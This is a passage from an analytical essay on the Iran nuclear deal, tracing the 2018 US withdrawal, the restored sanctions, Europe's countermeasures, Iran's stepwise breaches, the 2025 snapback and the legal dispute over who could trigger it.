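The Israeli files raised a more serious question about Iran's honesty. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, but Iran had kept the files hidden while telling inspectors that no such programme had existed. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at several places that Iran had never declared. This was a good reason to press for more inspections, and the United States could have done that more easily from inside the deal.

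### An exit without a complaint

The United States never tried to use the deal's dispute resolution mechanism. The text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) committed the US administration to "refrain from re-introducing or re-imposing" the lifted sanctions, "without prejudice to the dispute resolution process". A government that wanted to reimpose sanctions was therefore supposed to take a complaint to the Joint Commission first.

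That route was open and fairly quick. If Washington had complained on 8 May, the 35 days would have ended on 12 June, unless every member had agreed to extend them. Washington could then have notified the Security Council and vetoed the resolution to continue the relief. UN sanctions would have returned by mid-July, before the first round of American sanctions.

But to use the procedure, the United States would have had to accuse Iran of significant non-performance. Its best-documented example was a heavy water surplus that Iran had shipped out 18 months earlier, and its main objections were not about breaches. This is probably why it avoided the procedure, although the administration may also have wanted to act without hearing its allies' objections.

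The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2015 that governments would struggle to justify acting outside the deal against Iranian violations until they had exhausted its complaint process. This proved true when the United States left. Britain, France and Germany expressed "regret and concern" and said they would honour the deal, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Trump Withdraws from the Iran Nuclear Deal*. When the United States tried to start the snapback in August 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had given up the right to do so.

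The deal has no withdrawal clause, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to give three months' notice and explain its reasons. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it. Even then, it must give a year's notice. That rule did not help Iran, because the US government regarded the deal as political commitments rather than a treaty.

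When the United States left, it lost its seat on the Joint Commission and little else under the deal. It had deposited no money to forfeit, and no suspended penalty took effect against it. Mallard and Sabet write that many of the deal's framers thought a future administration would hesitate to defy a Security Council resolution. They overestimated the resolution, which did not order the United States to keep its own sanctions lifted.

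### Sanctions in two rounds

The US government gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran, depending on the industry. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) lists which sanctions returned after each period.

| Deadline | Main sanctions that followed |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2018 | Iran's purchases of dollar banknotes; gold and other metals; coal; large dealings in Iran's currency; government debt; the car industry. Licences for airliners, carpets and food also ended. |
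| 4 November 2018 | Oil and petrochemicals; the wider energy sector; shipping and ports; dealings with the central bank; financial messaging; insurance. |

Existing contracts received limited protection. Suppose an Italian firm had agreed in 2017 to sell ten pumps to an Iranian refinery and had delivered six by 4 November. It could still collect payment for those six, provided that no US person or bank handled the money. If it delivered the other four after that date, it risked sanctions, even though the trade was permitted when it signed the contract. The memorandum also directed officials to shift the cost of ending such business "primarily onto Iran" where they reasonably could.

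The restored US sanctions did not apply to business that companies had completed while the relief was in force. But they were much harsher on unfinished contracts than Resolution 2231 was meant to be if UN sanctions returned.

On 5 November the Treasury put more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft on its blacklists. Sales of food and medicine remained legal, but a seller had to find a bank willing to take the payment.

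### Why other countries' companies left

Companies from France, Germany and the United Kingdom left Iran even though their governments had not restored any sanctions. The oil company Total said in May 2018 that it would withdraw from its South Pars gas project unless Washington gave it a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing, Americans owned over 30 percent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. By its own account, it had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. It received no waiver and left in August.

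Other firms made similar calculations. The shipping company Maersk stopped taking new Iranian business, and the carmaker PSA suspended its joint ventures. Airbus could not deliver the rest of its order because its aircraft contain enough American parts to need a US licence. In November SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, cut off several Iranian banks. European governments could tell their companies that trade with Iran was legal, but could not compensate them for losing access to the American market.

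Oil buyers faced the same pressure. The United States gave eight of them temporary waivers to keep importing Iranian oil. JD Supra's *Reinstatement of Iran Sanctions* lists the expected recipients as China, India, South Korea, Japan, Italy, Greece, Taiwan and Turkey, with waivers to be renewed every 180 days. The United States let all the waivers expire in May 2019.

Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in April 2018. Exports fell to a little over one million by early 2019 and were usually below half a million in the second half of the year. These estimates come from companies that track tankers, and they vary because Iranian crews often switched off their ships' transponders. Exports began to recover in late 2020, mainly through discounted sales to Chinese refiners. By then Iran had gone through a recession, with inflation above 30 percent.

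### Europe's countermeasures

The EU first turned to its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 it extended the statute to the restored sanctions on Iran. The statute forbids European companies from obeying the listed American laws, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would be seriously harmed by not complying with the American laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

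Companies stood to lose much less by violating the statute than by violating the American sanctions. In Germany the maximum fine was €500,000, while a multinational that ignored the sanctions could lose its American business. A company could also say it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons, which a regulator would struggle to disprove.

One of the few court cases concerned Telekom Deutschland, which ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli in November 2018. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the ban on complying with US sanctions applied even if no American official had ordered the company to act. A company could end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested that it was obeying US sanctions, it had to prove otherwise. The national court also had to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company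 too much. The ruling made the statute easier to use in court, but it came three years after most companies had left.

The EU also tried to finance trade itself by making the European Investment Bank eligible to lend in Iran. The bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said it could not play an active role there. The bank borrows much of its money on international markets, including in dollars, and could not risk losing access to them.

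The E3's main effort was INSTEX, a company they set up on 31 January 2019 to handle trade with Iran without using dollars or moving money into or out of Iran. Suppose a French company sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the French seller, and a partner company in Iran would have the hospital pay the farm.

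INSTEX could work only if Europe bought about as much from Iran as it sold. Oil had made up most of Iran's exports to Europe, and European refiners had stopped buying it. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019, so there was little money in Europe for INSTEX to pass on to exporters. The E3 also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical goods, which American sanctions already allowed.

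INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020. Its European shareholders, by then ten countries, decided to close it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had complained from the start that a channel without oil revenue was of little use. Both explanations are partly true, but even if Iran had cooperated, non-oil exports such as pistachios could not have replaced its lost oil sales.

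President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a larger substitute in 2019, a credit line of about $15 billion secured by future Iranian oil. It needed American approval, and Trump did not give it. The Europeans had found no way to deliver the most valuable part of the relief without permission from the United States, which had withdrawn it.

### Iran's steps from 2019

President Hassan Rouhani first responded by seeking talks with the remaining participants. According to Illinois Public Media's *Trump*, he said that Iran's atomic energy organisation was ready to resume its nuclear work if the talks failed. Iran then kept to the uranium limits for another year, a policy it called "strategic patience".

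In early May 2019 the United States made two of those limits harder for Iran to keep. It threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran exchange surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium, or who stored its heavy water abroad. Iran could still comply by diluting the uranium or producing less, but it could no longer rely on exports, the method it had used most.

On 8 May 2019, a year after the American exit, Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing its limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. He gave the other participants 60 days to restore oil sales and banking links, and promised further steps if they did not. Iran announced four more reductions in its compliance at roughly 60-day intervals, the last in January 2020. In December 2020, its parliament ordered much larger ones.

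| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Enriched uranium stock passes the limit | 300 kg of gas, or 202.8 kg of uranium |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment reaches about 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Advanced centrifuges begin to accumulate enriched uranium | Research only, with no accumulation |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | None there for 15 years |
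| January 2020 | Iran drops the limit on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 at Natanz |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow | 3.67 percent |
| February 2021 | Iran produces a few grams of uranium metal | None for 15 years |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent at Natanz | 3.67 percent |
| November 2022 | Enrichment to 60 percent at Fordow | None there for 15 years |

Iran's first steps beyond the deal's limits were small. In November 2019 the IAEA measured 372.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, less than twice the limit. A year later it measured 2,442.9 kilograms, and in November 2022 it estimated 3,673.7 kilograms, including 62.3 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in early 2023 that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, compared with about a year when the United States left.

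The steps of 2019 fit Iran's description of them as a response to lost relief, but the later ones were also retaliation for attacks and a way to strengthen its position in talks with the Biden administration. Parliament passed its law days after the assassination of Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iran announced enrichment to 60 percent two days after an explosion damaged Natanz in April 2021, when the talks had already begun. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

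Mallard and Sabet think the threat of snapback may have kept Iran from going further, since Iran apparently hoped the procedure would expire unused in 2025. They acknowledge that only Iran's internal deliberations could confirm this. Iran's small steps are consistent with their view. A stock slightly over the limit was unlikely to persuade the Europeans to restore all UN sanctions, and each later step was only somewhat larger than the one before.

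### The loss of monitoring

Until February 2021, whenever Iran exceeded the deal's limits, inspectors could measure the breach within days. On 23 February 2021, as the law of December 2020 required, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted in the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But they lost regular access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts and to information on uranium ore concentrate, and they could no longer make the short-notice visits that help to find secret sites.

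Two days earlier, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated a temporary arrangement with Iran. Cameras would keep recording for three months, and Iran would hold the recordings, then hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions or delete them if it didn't. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month. It lapsed in June 2021, but many cameras kept running. In June 2022 the agency's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras.

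This loss was harder to undo than the larger stockpile. If both countries had returned to the deal, Iran could have diluted its uranium and inspectors could have weighed what remained, but inspectors could not have gone back to count the centrifuges Iran had built while no one was watching. Iran might have declared all of them, but the agency could not have checked that declaration against its own records. A few hundred undeclared advanced centrifuges would matter a great deal in a small secret plant.

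### Breaching as the only remedy

The deal lacked enforcement against participants other than Iran, a gap that Mallard and Sabet call its "Achilles heel". The negotiators had planned for serious breaches by Iran and assumed that the other side would commit none. Mallard and Sabet suggest that the negotiators may not have considered the possibility, or that the powers refused to accept penalties on themselves and Iran was too weak to insist.

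The United States could stop meeting its commitments by restoring sanctions, which hurt Iran directly. Iran's equivalent step was to enrich more uranium, which brought back no oil revenue and alarmed the Europeans, who had stayed in the deal and whose help Iran needed. In January 2020 the Europeans responded with a formal complaint of their own.

The deal also set no upper limit on this remedy. Tabaar reports that Rouhani's allies still argue that paragraph 36 let Iran expand its enrichment while technically remaining in the deal. The wording gives them some support, because once a party stops observing the 3.67 percent limit, the deal sets no other. But the same reading would let Iran enrich uranium to weapons grade in response to a modest loss of trade, as long as it built no bomb. The deal didn't require a response to be proportionate to the harm, or list steps that the other participants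 would have to accept as fair.

The best argument for Iran's breaches was that they gave it something to trade in later talks. They may have made Iran's return to the limits more urgent for Washington, although Joe Biden had already promised in his 2020 campaign to rejoin the deal if Iran complied. The breaches did not restore sanctions relief, and they gave the E3 grounds to accuse Iran of breaking the deal. Iran might have kept a better legal position by staying within every limit, but it would have continued to give up nuclear capacity for very little in return.

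### The guarantee that no president could give

Talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. The two sides had to agree which sanctions the United States would lift, what Iran would do with its uranium and new centrifuges, and who would move first. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had said in February that Iran would return to the deal's limits only after the United States lifted its sanctions in practice and Iran verified this.

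Six rounds of talks ended in June, after Iranians elected the conservative Ebrahim Raisi as president. His government returned to the talks in late November and put more emphasis on a guarantee that the United States would not leave again.

Biden could promise to stay in the deal for his own term, but he could not bind his successor. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which he had no prospect of getting. A treaty might not have helped much anyway, since President George W. Bush had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. An ordinary law could have restricted a president's power to restore sanctions, but many members of Congress at the time opposed the deal, and a later Congress could have repealed the law.

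The negotiators therefore looked for substitutes. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Congress could at least make a political statement of support. Such a statement would have embarrassed a future president who left the deal but would not have prevented the withdrawal.

Another idea was to give foreign companies a long period to finish their contracts if the United States withdrew again. This addressed the problem Total had faced, because a company could invest with some assurance of getting its money back. But this idea too depended on the next president honouring the grace period, and a cautious bank would have known that.

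Iran also wanted to keep its advanced centrifuges in sealed storage at home instead of destroying them or sending them abroad. This was the only substitute that did not depend on an American promise. If the United States left, Iran could reinstall the machines and expand its program much faster than in 2019, so a future president would have more to lose by leaving. The drawback was a shorter breakout time, which also affected governments that had kept their word. US officials already expected breakout time under a revived deal to be well below the original one year, because Iran's engineers had learned to build and run better machines.

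By March 2022 the text was almost complete. Russia then held up the talks by demanding that new sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine not affect its trade with Iran. After that dispute eased, Iran and the United States disagreed over whether Washington would remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organisations. The EU circulated what it called a final text in August. In its reply, Iran again asked for stronger guarantees. It also wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry into the undeclared uranium traces, but the United States and the E3 would not give up the inquiry in exchange for a deal.

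The guarantee was therefore one of several obstacles, and resolving it might not have saved the talks. In September Iran began a violent crackdown on protesters, and Western governments were accusing it of supplying Russia with drones. Both made any concession to Iran harder for those governments to defend at home. In November 2022, on the sidelines of an election rally in California, Biden said that the deal was "dead" but that his administration would not announce it.

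## How did the snapback come to be used in 2025?

After talks on reviving the deal failed in 2022, the E3 waited almost three more years before starting the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June, and inspectors could no longer check Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The E3 had offered to postpone the expiry if Iran met three conditions, but Iran did not meet them. The Security Council then voted down two resolutions that would have kept the sanctions lifted.

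### Why the E3 waited

The E3 could have gone to the Council at almost any time after Iran's first breaches in July 2019, but until 2022 they still hoped to save the deal. In their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2025), they cite the 2021 and 2022 talks and two proposals by the Joint Commission's coordinator, both of which they say Iran refused.

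After 2022 little of the deal was left to save, but a snapback could still have made matters worse. Iranian officials often hinted that Iran would respond by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would end the legal basis for inspections. In *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, Grajewski (2025) thought this might be a bluff, since Iran had already restricted inspectors severely. She still expected a withdrawal to end diplomacy and strengthen calls for military action.

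The E3 could also expect only limited gains. American sanctions already blocked most trade with Iran, and Grajewski doubted that both Russia and China would enforce restored UN sanctions. She thought the main effect would be political and legal. Every UN member would again have a duty to restrict dealings with Iran, so Russia and China would find it harder to persuade other states to trade with it.

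While the expiry date was years away, the E3 lost little legally by waiting, because they could restore the same sanctions later. But if the snapback lapsed on 18 October 2025, Russia or China could veto any new UN sanctions on Iran.

### Iran's programme and the June war

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than 48 times the deal's limit. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, seven times as much as in November 2022. The 60 percent stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms in about four weeks. By Holdren's figures, a bomb takes roughly 31 to 40 kilograms of this material, so Iran was adding close to one bomb's worth a month. Its enrichment plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges, though the deal let it keep only 6,104 installed.

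Iran was negotiating with the United States at the time. President Trump had called for talks after returning to office, and the two governments held five rounds, according to *Statement by H.E. Mr. Seyed Abbas Araghchi* (Araghchi, 2025). Abbas Araghchi (also spelled Araqchi), one of Iran's negotiators in 2015, was by then its foreign minister.

On 12 June, shortly before the sixth round, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had drafted the resolution, which passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

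The Board's finding was mainly about old, undeclared work rather than the new stockpile. Inspectors had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites that had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. But it put off deciding when to report this to the Security Council, and it supported the talks with Washington. The E3 did not need the finding to start the snapback, but it strengthened their political case.

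Iran responded on 12 June by telling the agency that it would install faster IR-6 centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow and open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the Isfahan site on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day.

The United States joined the strikes, which lasted until 24 June. They hit seven facilities known to have contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and also hit the unfinished Arak reactor. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

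The war appeared to have stopped Iran from enriching uranium, but it also left the agency unable to say where the existing stock was. Araghchi had written on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran had probably moved the 60 percent uranium to a deep underground site at Isfahan, where American strikes then blocked the entrance.

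### The offer to postpone the expiry

In July the E3 offered Iran what they called a "limited, one-time" extension, reportedly of six months. They set three conditions and kept the offer open after starting the snapback. The table compares the conditions, as the E3 described them in a statement of 28 September 2025, with what Iran had done by then.

| Condition | Iran's response by late September |
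|---|---|
| Resume direct talks with the United States, without preconditions | It proposed "intermediate options" instead, according to France. |
| Return to compliance with its safeguards agreement | It let inspectors into some undamaged sites and agreed procedures with the IAEA, but gave no access to the bombed plants. |
| Address its highly enriched uranium | It gave the IAEA no report accounting for the stock. |

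The second and third conditions were things Iran already owed the IAEA under its safeguards agreement. The first was harder for Iran to accept, because Israel had attacked while Iran was in talks with Washington, and the United States had then joined the attack. Araghchi said Iran had "no reason to trust Americans" (UNifeed, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, 2025).

Grajewski argued that only the United States could make the offer credible, by promising not to take part in further strikes while Iran cooperated with inspectors. The E3 could not make that promise on Washington's behalf. She also suggested lowering Iran's enrichment ceiling in stages, from about 60 percent in the first month to 20 percent by the third and 3.67 percent by the sixth. Her plan would have given Iran some security in return for revealing where its uranium was.

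The E3 could not grant the extension alone either, because only another Council resolution could change the expiry date. Even if Iran had satisfied the Europeans, the United States, Russia or China could have vetoed the extension.

In an August letter, the E3 warned that they would start the snapback if there was no satisfactory solution by the end of the month, according to the German broadcaster DW. That deadline left just enough time to complete the process before Russia took over the Council presidency on 1 October, because the 30 days from a notification sent on 31 August would end the day before. Grajewski thought that if the process continued into Russia's presidency, Russia might use its control of procedure to obstruct the snapback, although refusing to hold a vote would not have kept the sanctions lifted.

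Meanwhile, Iran and the IAEA were discussing how to restart inspections. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and on 30 July it reminded Iran that a check was overdue. In a draft of 14 August, Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For the bombed sites, Iran would send a report within a month of concluding the arrangement, and the two sides would negotiate the next steps only after that.

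The agency replied the next day that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to a September report also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A further meeting on 22 August produced no agreement, and neither did a meeting between European and Iranian diplomats in Geneva on 25 August, according to *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August, but the strikes had not damaged that plant, so the visit did little to address the E3's concerns.

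### From notification to the return of sanctions

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) notified the Council on 28 August in a joint letter, each also acting in its own right. The E3's *Letter dated 28 August 2025* lists breaches reported by the IAEA, including the uranium stock, enrichment at Fordow, excess heavy water and the end of the deal's extra monitoring. Most of the figures come from a report of 31 May, before the strikes. The letter also mentions seven rounds of meetings with Iran over the previous year. The E3 promised to tell the Council if Iran resolved the problem within 30 days.

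On 9 September Araghchi and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. They did not publish the text. Grossi said it gave a "clear understanding of the procedures for inspections", but Araghchi told Iranian television that the two sides would still have to discuss the nature of the inspectors' access, on the basis of reports that Iran would issue. The Europeans objected that the arrangement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

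Critics suspected Iran of stalling. *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), by the American advocacy group JINSA, argues that the timetable let Iran delay until Russia held the presidency. Iran's August draft gives this suspicion some support. If the Cairo arrangement kept the draft's one-month period, Iran's report on the bombed sites would not have been due until about 9 October, nine days before the snapback expired, and talks on access would only have started then. Without the arrangement's text, outsiders cannot tell whether Grossi had obtained a faster timetable.

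South Korea, the Council's president for September, put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The Council voted on it on 19 September.

| Vote | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour (4) | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Against (9) | Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining (2) | Guyana, South Korea |

The draft received four of the nine votes it needed. South Korea, which had submitted the draft, abstained, saying it wanted to encourage more diplomacy.

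The British representative warned that adopting the draft resolution would have "permanently terminated" the six old resolutions and taken the issue off the Council's agenda, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A government that wanted to delay sanctions but keep the threat of them therefore had no good option. Several members that voted against the draft, including Greece and Sierra Leone, still called for a diplomatic solution in the remaining days.

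On 26 September, Russia and China proposed delaying the snapback by extending Resolution 2231 for six months, to 18 April 2026, with the possibility of a further extension. Their draft also encouraged Iran to keep working with the IAEA and urged the deal's original participants to resume negotiations immediately. It failed by 4 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, and every member voted as it had a week earlier.

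The proposed delay was as long as the one the E3 had reportedly offered, but Iran would not have had to do anything first. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the delay would extend the arrangements "in their entirety" (Iran Watch, *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote*, 2025), which suggests that the snapback would have been extended too. The E3 could still have threatened to use it until April, but they would have gained no inspections in return for waiting.

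Other members raised the same objection. Sierra Leone wanted "concrete and timebound steps" to restore access and lower enrichment levels, and Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The American representative called the draft "hollow". Pakistan supported it because it thought any progress required more time.

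The 30 days ended at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT). The E3 welcomed the return of all six resolutions. Russia's representative had already told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

### Two accounts of the failure

The E3 said Iran had two months to take steps that were "fair and achievable" and did not take them. France's representative told the Council on 26 September that the E3 had spent the previous eight days in talks, including with Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian. He said Iran had refused even the "minimal demand" of cooperating with inspectors and disclosing where its highly enriched uranium was.

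Iranian leaders blamed Washington. Araghchi suggested that Iran and France had made progress on a framework for an extension, but France was "unable to secure the approval of the United States". Pezeshkian also said that the Americans had rejected understandings between Iran and the Europeans, and that US officials had failed to attend a planned meeting. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, said on 24 September that "we're talking to" Iran, but did not confirm any meeting.

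The two governments also argued about whether inspectors were in Iran at all. France complained that they could not enter the most sensitive plants, such as Natanz. Araghchi answered that it was "absolutely wrong" to say inspectors were not in the country. Both could be right, because the agency had access to Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran but not to the bombed sites.

The E3's account has stronger evidence on inspections and the uranium stock. The IAEA confirmed in early September that it could not inspect the bombed plants or verify the stock, and Iran did not need American approval to report what it knew. Even if the blocked entrance at Isfahan kept Iran from reaching the material, Iran could have declared where it had put it.

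Iran's complaint is more plausible on the talks with Washington. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the IAEA on 15 September that Iran's enrichment capability "must be completely dismantled". Iran insisted that any agreement recognise its right to enrich. The E3 were therefore asking Iran to start talks with the United States, which had already announced a demand that Iran had ruled out. But Araghchi gave no details of the framework he said Washington had blocked, so there is no way to judge whether it would have met the other two conditions.

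### How the expiry date affected the bargaining

The expiry date in Resolution 2231 best explains why the E3 acted in August 2025. In their notification, they wrote that they had decided to act "before the termination of provisions" of the resolution. Iran had been breaking the deal's limits for six years, so the breaches alone cannot explain the timing. The loss of inspections in June was new and serious, but the E3 were still willing to wait another six months if the expiry date was also pushed back.

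A simple calculation shows how a deadline changes the value of waiting. Let D be the value to the E3 of a settlement, S the value of restored sanctions and L the value of letting the snapback lapse. Assume that they prefer D to S and S to L, and that p is the chance that waiting a little longer brings a settlement. While the snapback remains available, waiting is worth

pD + (1 − p)S

This is more than S however small p is, so it makes sense to wait. At the last opportunity, a failure to settle leaves the E3 with L instead of S. Waiting is then better only if

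p > (S − L) / (D − L)

If a settlement is worth 10, restored sanctions 6 and a lapse 0, the E3 should hold off only when they think the chance of a settlement is above 60 percent. This calculation leaves out the growth of Iran's stockpile during a delay, which was a reason to act sooner.

The 30-day countdown let the E3 act without ending negotiations immediately, because they could stop it if Iran met their demands. Stopping it became riskier after mid-September, when it was too late for a new countdown to finish before the deadline. If the E3 had stopped the countdown in return for a promise that Iran then broke, they would have had no snapback left. Stopping it therefore made sense only if Iran acted first or the Council extended the deadline. This helps explain why the E3 wanted access to the bombed sites rather than the procedures agreed in Cairo.

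The same deadline gave Iran a reason to delay. If the E3 hesitated until 18 October, Iran would be permanently free of the UN sanctions. Accepting the E3's offer meant revealing the location of its uranium and resuming talks with a government that had just bombed it, in return for a six-month postponement of the threat and no new sanctions relief. The UN sanctions would also do less damage than in 2017, when Iran was selling oil freely, because American sanctions had already done most of the economic harm.

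So the threat became more believable as the expiry approached, but by then Iran had less to lose from it. In 2015, the Council could have prevented the later rush by tying the expiry to an IAEA conclusion that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, instead of to a fixed date. Iran would then have gained nothing by waiting. But it would have had no assurance that the threat would ever end, so it would probably have refused those terms.

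The deadline did lead to some cooperation. Iran readmitted inspectors to Bushehr in the last days before the E3's August deadline and signed the Cairo arrangement during the snapback countdown, although it had been talking to the IAEA since July. It said it would suspend the arrangement once the sanctions returned, and formally cancelled it after the IAEA Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

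## Who was entitled to trigger the snapback?

Only a "JCPOA participant State" may start the snapback, which it does by notifying the Security Council. The United States sent such a notification in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected it. The E3 sent theirs in August 2025. Most of the Council treated it as valid, but Russia, China and Iran called it void. Resolution 2231 names no one to settle such a dispute, so in both years the outcome depended on how other governments and UN officials responded.

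### The American attempt of 2020

On 14 August 2020, the United States asked the Security Council to indefinitely extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end on 18 October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and the other 11 members abstained. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's "significant non-performance". If the notification was valid, the embargo would return along with the other old sanctions.

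The State Department set out its legal case in a memo. Paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council's resolution names seven states, including the United States, and the EU as the "JCPOA participants". Paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" notify the Council. The department read the list as a fixed definition. It argued that the drafters had narrowed the group by adding the word "State" to exclude the EU, and could also have written "currently" participating if they had wanted to exclude a state that left.

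On this view, only another Council resolution could remove a name. The department compared the list to a 2020 resolution on Mali, which defined "the Malian parties" as the government and certain armed groups. No single government could decide that one of those parties no longer counted. *The "Snapback" of UN Sanctions on Iran* (2020), from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, concluded that the United States would remain a participant "in perpetuity" because it could veto any resolution to remove its name.

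The department also argued that restoring American sanctions had broken only the deal's political commitments, and that the United States still complied with the resolution's binding paragraphs.

The E3 replied to the US notification the same day, saying it was not "effective". *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*, an International Crisis Group analysis (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020), reports that their letter encouraged others to object in writing. Every Security Council member did so except the United States and the Dominican Republic.

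No member submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so the task fell to the Council's president. Indonesia held the presidency in August and Niger in September, and neither submitted one. The United States lobbied both countries to submit a draft that it could veto. It did not think it needed a vote, but some diplomats believed it wanted one to make the process look more regular. The United States never submitted its own draft to veto, though FDD had pointed out that it could. On 31 August it vetoed an Indonesian resolution on counter-terrorism, and other members took the veto partly as a reprimand.

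When the 30 days ended on 19 September, Pompeo declared that virtually all the UN sanctions were back and that every UN member had to enforce them. Most governments ignored the declaration, and the arms embargo lapsed in October as scheduled. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the notification in a letter to the Council and accepted that the sanctions remained lifted.

### A fixed list or a current role

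In September 2020, two retired American ambassadors, Pickering and Luers, answered the State Department in *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, which collected US officials' statements about leaving the deal. In May 2018, the White House announced that Trump was "terminating" US participation. His national security adviser, John Bolton, told reporters that the United States was not using the resolution "because we're out of the deal". In August 2018, American lawyers told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) of the "decision to cease participation".

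Pickering and Luers argued that a state can bind itself by a clear public declaration. Under the doctrine of estoppel, it also cannot abandon a position that others have relied on. Four specialists in international law endorsed their conclusions, among them Larry Johnson, a former legal adviser to the IAEA and senior UN lawyer.

The wording of paragraph 10 gives the American reading some support, since it lists the participants by name and attaches no conditions. But that reading stretches the word "participant" to cover a government that had publicly stopped participating. Under it, a government that has left the deal could also end it for everyone who stayed.

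The opposing reading has a weakness too. The deal has no withdrawal clause, so if participation depends on a state's conduct, someone has to judge when it has ended. Iran relied on this reading in 2025, when Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called participation "a dynamic condition" that depends on good-faith compliance (Iran's mission to the UN, *Letter dated 21 July 2025*, 2025). He claimed that the E3 were no longer participants because they had failed to protect trade, supported the strikes of June 2025, and joined a G7 statement that urged Iran not to rebuild its enrichment programme. By that test, a government accused of a breach could disqualify its accusers by accusing them in return. Iran's own status would also be doubtful, since it had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years.

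A narrower test would avoid both problems. A state named in paragraph 10 would remain a participant until it announced that it had left. Under this test, the United States could not have notified the Council in 2020, but the E3 could have in 2025. The resolution does not state this test explicitly. But the test requires no judgement about any state's compliance, and it fits how most of the Council responded both times.

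### Had the E3 completed the complaint procedure?

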